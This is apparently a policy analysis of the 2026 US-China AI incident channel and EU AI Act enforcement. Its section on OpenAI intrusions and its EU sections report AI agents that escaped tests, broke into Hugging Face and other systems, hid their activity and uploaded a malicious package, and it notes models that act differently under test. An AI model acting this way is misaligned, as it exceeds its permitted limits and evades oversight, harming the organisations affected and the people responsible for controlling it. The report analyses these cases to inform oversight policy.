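Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May. The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the agreement in public remarks. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw a similar difference across the summit, with Washington publicizing deals and Beijing a doctrine.

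In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side in talks planned for September, according to Quartz (2026). China had not yet decided which ministries would take part.

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Afterwards he said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

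### The two September texts

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day, with AI seventh of eight. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the American list.

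| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "SI" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |
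| Arms control | Trump argued for talks between the United States, Russia and China | Not mentioned |

"Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump dislikes the usual term because he thinks "artificial" means fake. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader could conclude that nothing that went wrong in 2026 was an "SI incident". Neither text defines the term, and both omit the test from Bessent's New York proposal, that an incident should be able to threaten national security.

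The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress had been slow by November because American officials disagreed about the memorandum.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China. Xi asked the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was probably complaining politely about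 export controls.

### Shenzhen and the missing November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, had already published a more demanding agenda, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for common grades of risk, a shared definition of a serious loss of control, and agreement on which incidents the governments should report, how quickly, and what would follow if one of them failed to report. The account cited people involved in the negotiations, so the list may reflect what Chinese officials wanted.

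Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, but the published accounts of the meeting mention no progress on the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no other outlet appears to have given a date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still described the exchange as planned for that month. 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър* reports that He Lifeng praised the trade consultations at a 4 December meeting with the head of an American consultancy, but it does not mention an AI round.

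China's commerce ministry confirmed the New York talks within four days. No similar confirmation had appeared by 5 December, eight days after the supposed meeting, which makes a formal round somewhat less likely. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, Florida, where he and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year. Neither September text sets out any work for the AI dialogue at the summit. VOA quoted Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a private conversation about the incident channel seems more likely than a G20 agreement on frontier risks.

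### The oral understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports him saying that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If both governments accept this, it goes well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

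The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker than for the Lima principle. Both governments published the Lima principle in nearly the same words, but VOA found no written statement from the Shenzhen talks that included the understanding. The Chinese readout calls for keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, or he may have repeated his usual line about human control, which Bessent then took as a promise about weapons.

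Bessent's wording is inconsistent. He asked for human involvement in "any" military decision but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions, and he did not define "major". Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. Those guns would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but probably not a ban on autonomy in major actions.

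Human involvement is just as vaguely defined. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. In a campaign against 1,000 targets, the first option would require one human decision and the second would require 1,000. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

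Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### The OpenAI intrusions

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked OpenAI's own systems. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700 and cite investigations that found the agents had tried to hide their activity. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had also hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

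The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists other cases from the same summer. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations, and models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their tests. Either government might therefore have to explain an accident to the other.

The organisations that OpenAI's agents are known to have entered were in countries friendly to the United States, which had little reason to suspect an American attack. A Chinese ministry might well have suspected one if the agents had entered its systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

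But a government can warn of an accident only if it knows about it. The German Marshall Fund cites a September Reuters report that first made public that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Washington and Beijing both have ways to learn of such cases. Trump's AI task force told developers in October to report security incidents, and Chinese rules require organisations to report serious ones.

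The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September, could help on the American side. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might notice an escape that the company had missed or chosen not to report.

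### How the channel could work

By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The right-hand column below shows one possible design, which neither government has proposed.

| Element | What officials have made public | A possible rule |
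|---|---|---|
| Definition | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | An AI system acts outside its operator's control, or criminals use one, and the effects could reach the other country |
| Threshold | A threat to national security, in Bessent's proposal only | Any entry into power, water, health, financial or military systems, even without damage |
| Officials | None named | Duty officers available at all hours, with technical advisers and quick access to leaders |
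| Authentication | Nothing | A dedicated encrypted text line, changing codes and daily test messages |
| Content of an alert | Nothing | Time, systems affected, network addresses in use, whether the agent is still active, steps taken to stop it |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Updates every few hours, a technical contact and a final written account |

Defining an incident is the hardest part politically. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit, Bessent gave uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as examples. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model or a market crash would count too. If theft counts, Washington could use the channel to complain about distillation every week, and Chinese officials might stop treating its messages as urgent. The channel would be better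 reserved for events that need an answer within hours, with older disputes left to the dialogue.

A threshold based on damage would be simple, but it would delay the warning until an agent had already done harm. One based on the type of system would cause some false alarms, which are less harmful than a missed warning from a power grid.

Authentication needs more care than it did during the Cold War because AI can imitate an official's voice. A text line with codes prevents voice impersonation, and daily tests would quickly reveal a failure of the line.

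Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two sides need only recognise their shared vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. According to China Daily, Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good incident to practise on, because neither side would have to reveal much new information.

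### An agent in a power grid

In this hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent on a Saturday when the agent escapes and enters the control network of a Chinese power company. The power stays on, but Chinese engineers find an intruder that is using American servers and could cause a blackout. Their government has to decide whether the United States is preparing an attack.

The American company notices the escape after two hours and tells its government an hour later. An American duty officer sends an alert with the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers the agent is using, and a promise to shut them down. Chinese engineers check the addresses against their own records and block them. The company's staff answer technical questions through the two governments, and an American official sends updates until both sides agree that the agent has gone.

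A detailed alert is persuasive because a real attacker would not want to give the target the information it needs to end the attack. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They think Washington would send such an alert after 90% of accidents but during only 10% of real attacks. Once the alert arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 7%.

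A short message that calls the intrusion an accident but gives no details would achieve much less. If Washington would send one after 90% of accidents and during 80% of attacks, the estimated probability of an attack falls only from 40% to 37%.

The channel also makes silence more alarming. If Chinese officials expect a detailed alert after 90% of accidents and none comes, their estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 86%. But the company may not have noticed the escape, or may have told nobody. If Washington learns of only half of all accidents in time, and so sends alerts after 45% of them, the correct estimate is 52%. Chinese officials who overestimated how much American companies tell their government could therefore mistake an unreported accident for an attack. To avoid such mistakes, each side needs to know how well the other's domestic reporting works.

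### Older hotlines and accident agreements

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original line, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, was a teleprinter link. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

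The Washington-Moscow hotline set a useful precedent in June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going only to help the ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American intervention in the war.

The hotline agreement did not require either side to report anything. A second agreement, in 1971, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war. The country responsible for the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to warn of an escaped agent and help stop it.

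The closest model for the incident channel may be the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster that April, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the convention within five months. It requires them to warn any country an accident may affect and to provide the accident's time, place and nature. China and the United States have both joined. Like the AI channel, it deals with accidents at civilian facilities whose operators may want to hide them. But other countries can detect radiation and recognise that it came from a reactor accident, whereas an AI intrusion may look like ordinary espionage.

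Washington and Beijing have a mixed record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has sometimes refused contact to show its anger, which would defeat the purpose of an incident channel. Requiring duty officers to acknowledge every alert, whatever the state of relations, would help if both sides complied.

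Routine arrangements have lasted better. Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well their forces had followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). A similar yearly review of AI alerts would let both sides complain about late or missing warnings.

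### Obstacles to the dialogue

The chip dispute that helped to ruin the Geneva meeting continues. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American commerce department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy this computing power had been renting it in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

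Distillation has become a second dispute. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Beijing would have to report accidents at these companies, among others, and they may hesitate to give their government details that it would pass on to Washington.

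Trump's refusal to slow down limits what the dialogue can achieve, but it matters less for the incident channel, because the two countries can warn each other of accidents while they compete. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the competition itself would change little. He also thought the proposal lacked a role for private companies, which will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong.

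Bessent and He meet regularly and have access to their leaders, so they can settle disputes that junior officials could not. But the Treasury and a trade delegation are unlikely to have experts on escaped agents. Choosing them also ties AI safety to the trade relationship. In September, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months, and by early December the two governments were quarrelling over an American warning about doing business in China, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). If the trade consultations break down, the AI dialogue could stop with them, though a separate technical team could keep the incident channel open.

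### How much to discuss

The case for narrow talks is that both governments can benefit from them without trusting each other or giving anything up. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes technical exchanges on how to build secure test environments and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Each country would be safer if the other's laboratories got better at both, though some of the same knowledge could help a rival build more capable agents.

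Supporters of a broader agreement point out that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting outside checks on its laboratories, and chips are the obvious thing to offer.

One difficulty is that Beijing could end the checks at any time, and Washington could not take back the chips it had already sold. The H200 is also a weaker incentive than it was, since Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few. Rented computing power would suit such a bargain better because the United States could cut it off if China broke its word, but Washington restricted such rentals in November. Chan thinks a grand bargain is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated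 with China, said at the same Brookings event as Sheehan that arms control is the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

Opponents of any talks argue that Beijing will use them to gather information and slow the United States down. Trump said after the Washington summit that "they want to stop our progress". An alert could reveal what an unreleased American model can do. Friendly meetings might also persuade the public that governments have the danger under control when they have agreed on very little.

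These are good reasons to limit what officials disclose and to keep model designs and unrepaired software flaws out of the discussions, but they are weaker reasons to reject an incident channel. The sender decides what goes into each alert, and in the power grid example the Chinese engineers would already have found the intruder. They would lack evidence that the intrusion was an accident, and the United States would have a strong reason to provide it.

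## August to December 2026: European enforcement and the case for a separate approach

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the EU, although one of the websites that OpenAI's agents hijacked in 2026 was German. European officials can instead learn of such accidents through the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to Brussels. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

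### What the AI Act requires

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All such companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical records. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society.

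The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of leading models, and that a developer above the threshold can argue for an exception. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their largest training runs in advance, so the deadline can fall before the model is finished.

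According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, developers of these models must:

- test them with up-to-date methods, including attempts to defeat their safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from their development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack

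Open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption. The Commission's guidance names four dangers: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Act relies on companies to judge their own risks and on the Commission to check their judgement. It does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training.

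### The Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting these broad duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, use outside testers in most cases, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

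Companies that sign the EU code of practice can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation. The European Commission's list of signatories includes no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

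The EU has since loosened other parts of the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The package moved many deadlines for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It left the duties for frontier models in place and gave the Commission's AI Office more to do. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office now has sole charge of products that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such product.

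### Powers and fines

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of steps through which officials can escalate. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, which can include access to source code.

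The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market, but the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from that market. He is wrong about the power to request restrictions, but roughly right that a fine is the strongest sanction behind it.

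The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory lose 15% of it, although fines must be proportionate. The Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

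Enforcement takes time. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. Christoph writes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but it did not fine the company until December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for frontier models would come in December 2028, by which time the models that went wrong in 2026 will be long out of date.

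The AI Office also has few people for the job. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, The Next Web reported. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their models' break-ins before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). These accounts can both be true, since the companies may have briefed the Commission but not Parliament.

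The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the 30 or so were companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A separate, smaller safety inquiry sent questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to some of the most advanced developers.

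Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed on 9 October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day she met the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that includes Yoshua Bengio.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. Three days later, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own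 agents are doing. The Code's five-day reporting period begins only when the company learns of an incident.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. By 5 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation and fined neither company.

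### Does the law cover a laboratory test?

The companies' best defence is an exemption in the Act for "research, testing and development" before a model goes on the market. The incidents all began in tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to them. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave it.

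A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise in which the rules would not apply during testing but would start to apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. This would justify a duty to report the escape, but it is a poor basis for punishing a company that failed to prevent it, because the company would have had no duty to assess the risk beforehand.

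Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers to address risks that come from a model's "development", a word that would have little purpose if duties began only at launch. Bloomberg's sources suggested that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 cannot settle the matter alone, because a company could reply that "development" refers only to the development of models that later go on sale.

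The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The law has an exception for purely internal use, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that it does not cover models with systemic risk. That supports applying the law to a model that a company already uses to run its business, but it is less clear that the drafters meant to count a safety test as use.

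The facts of the OpenAI case may matter more than these arguments. The Next Web identifies one of the models as Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Sol was on sale in Europe when it broke out, OpenAI already had full duties towards it and would struggle to rely on an exemption for models not yet on the market. Anthropic has a similar problem with Mythos 5, which selected partners had been using since June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software, during a badly configured test.

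Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation and told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". If the Act does contain a broad exemption, he says, the EU will have to change the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it will rule only if someone brings a case.

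### Five arguments for a separate approach

Supporters of a more independent European policy rely on five claims:

1. Europe bears risks from models that it does not build.
2. Foreign governments and companies can withdraw access to those models.
3. Washington and Beijing may settle terms without Europe.
4. The European market gives the EU leverage over developers.
5. Independent testing would earn other countries' trust.

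Few people make all five arguments. EU officials and members of the European Parliament tend to emphasise risk and the market, while Macron has talked more about access.

The claim about risk is the easiest to defend. Virkkunen told dpa-AFX that today's dangers are mainly in cybersecurity but that terrorists could later use powerful models, for example to develop biological weapons. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said of the Hugging Face break-in that "we got lucky this time". The malicious package on PyPI could have reached a European company as easily as an American one. These risks justify good safety rules, but the rules need not be European, since Europeans would also benefit if the United States made its developers take proper precautions. The reason for a separate EU rule is that American officials can decide what to require and which incident reports to pass on, and Europeans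 have no vote on either.

The Anthropic shutdown in June showed that access can disappear suddenly. ECFR had warned in February that relying on one superpower's AI exposes a country to coercion, and gave the example of Washington using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Slow access is also a problem. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing an Anthropic Mythos model in September, five months after the company announced the first one and more than three months after it agreed in principle to share it. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, so the delay with Mythos was not inevitable.

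Virkkunen has said that developers must give the Commission access where necessary from August 2026, according to Agence Europe. But this obligation applies only if the company offers the model in Europe. If Washington stopped all exports of a model, or its developer chose not to launch it in the EU, the Commission could not require access to it.

The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European leaders fear any part of American policy, including export controls on chips, could change in a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have so far agreed on little more than an incident channel, which they have not finished designing, so they have hardly set terms for other countries. But the channel does not oblige either government to warn Brussels of an incident. The AI Act's reporting duty partly makes up for this, at least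 for developers that sell in Europe and know what their models have done.

### How far the market and testing go

Brookings argues that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. There is some evidence of this for AI. Most leading American developers signed the Code, and the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing them to, which suggests the administration thinks the Commission has influence over them. A few days before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

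This is stronger evidence that paperwork changed than that models became safer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and signing it did not prevent the break-ins. It is also unclear whether the law helped ENISA. Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, two months before the Commission could demand anything, and the Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference.

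In a hypothetical case, the developer with a €20 billion turnover makes €3 billion of it in the EU, of which €1 billion is profit. The maximum fine would take 60% of a year's European profit, but the company would still rather fix the problem than leave. Leaving would become the better choice if staying cost more than €1 billion a year, perhaps because the White House threatened the company for sharing its models with Brussels. The EU therefore has substantial leverage, but it is limited by how much the European market is worth to the company.

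Open-weight models weaken the leverage further. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and developers ranked it above the best American models in a blind coding test. The Commission can fine Moonshot or tell it to withdraw the model, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

The argument about testing is promising, but no results support it yet. Christoph writes that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if enforcement produces information they can use. A country without the staff to test Mythos or Astra might well prefer a European finding to the developer's own, or to one from a government that wants its companies to dominate the market.

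Other countries would need to see the findings, though, and Article 55 requires the Commission to protect companies' trade secrets. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and a model with its safeguards removed can give very different results from the one customers use.

Europe has a conflict of interest too. Virkkunen is responsible for enforcing the rules on frontier models and for Europe's "technological sovereignty", which includes helping European companies to compete. If the AI Office treated Mistral more gently than OpenAI, other governments would notice. Publishing the same tests for European, American and Chinese models would be the simplest way to show that it treats companies equally.

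### The objections

The most practical objection is that Europe depends too heavily on US companies and the US government to enforce its rules against them. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". It says Washington could respond to a serious middle-power effort by attaching conditions to sales of advanced chips, tightening cloud contracts, using security relationships as pressure or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings is discussing joint industrial projects, but Washington could use the same tools in response to a fine. Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could raise tensions with Washington.

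American politicians share many of the same concerns. That is a better reply than the usual one, that American chipmakers also depend on European machines, because this dependence gives Brussels as much reason for restraint as it gives Washington. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several American states were also investigating the incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. An EU case about escaped agents would be harder to describe as an attack on American business than a case about online speech.

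Another objection is that rules slow European companies down. Meta made this argument against the Code, and the Commission partly accepted it when it delayed the high-risk duties. The objection is weaker for frontier rules, because the computing threshold spares most start-ups. It still has some merit, because a small company that crosses the threshold must do much of the same testing as Google with far fewer staff. But Europe's shortage of frontier developers has more to do with money. Private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings, and Lagodinsky says Europe still lacks "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

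Divisions among EU members seriously hinder foreign policy, where decisions generally need unanimity, but they matter less for enforcement because the Commission itself fines developers of general-purpose models. This avoids the problem Christoph describes in data protection, where 27 national authorities have been slow and inconsistent. A government could still lobby the Commission to go easy on a company. France itself seems to prefer voluntary measures. In November, Macron launched the Paris Call, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. The French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

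Some analysts worry more about Western unity. The Atlantic Council's *Recommendations for coordinating US-EU policy* argues that combining American economic power with EU regulation would make their response to China more credible. A public fight over Anthropic and OpenAI would make that harder, and Chinese officials would welcome it. But unity requires an American position that Europe can support. In a later paper, the Atlantic Council criticizes Washington's export policy as unpredictable and too inattentive to allies' interests. European silence about escaped agents would not correct either problem.

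The hardest objection is that Europe wants both to catch up and to be careful. Virkkunen told dpa-AFX that fierce competition could push companies to release products they have not tested enough. A European laboratory trying to overtake OpenAI would face the same pressure, as well as pressure from governments that had spent billions and wanted results. Its public owners could order it to slow down, but an official who had promised voters a European champion would find that order difficult to give.

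### Separate law, separate testing and separate models

These objections do not apply equally, because a "separate European approach" can mean three different policies.

| Policy | What exists in December 2026 | What it does for Europe | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate law | The AI Act, with fines since August | Sets duties and brings incident reports to Brussels | Cannot reach models withheld from Europe or copies already downloaded |
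| Separate testing | ENISA's tests of two American models, and the AI Office's power to evaluate | Gives Europe its own evidence about dangers | Few staff and no published results |
| Separate frontier models | Early research projects and plans for shared computers | Protects against loss of access | Enormous cost, years of delay and one more competitor in the race |

The case for a separate law is strong as long as the EU enforces it. The law costs little compared with building models, and it already gives the Commission information it would not otherwise have. The break-ins also showed that companies cannot always control their systems during tests, which is a good reason to settle the research exemption quickly.

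Separate testing makes the law much more useful, because the Commission cannot easily judge a company's risk assessment without its own evidence. The law also helps testing, because a legal right to demand access is more secure than relying on companies to grant it voluntarily. When the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain in September, the British institute had no legal claim to them. If the same request covered a model on sale in the EU, the company would have to choose between annoying the White House and risking a fine. Nobody knows which it would choose, but the possible fine would give the Commission some leverage.

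Of the three projects, only European frontier models could protect Europe if Washington cut off access permanently, which is why ECFR considers them the safer route to sensitive government uses. In the meantime, they do the least for safety, because a European model would not stop an American or Chinese agent from escaping. The EU could fund such a model for the sake of its independence, but it should not count the money as spending on safety.

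Europe therefore does not have to win the AI race before it enforces its rules. Brookings is right that rules alone leave Europe dependent. But 36 people is a small staff to supervise the world's most advanced models, and hiring another hundred would cost far less than a single large training run.

### What still connects Washington and Brussels

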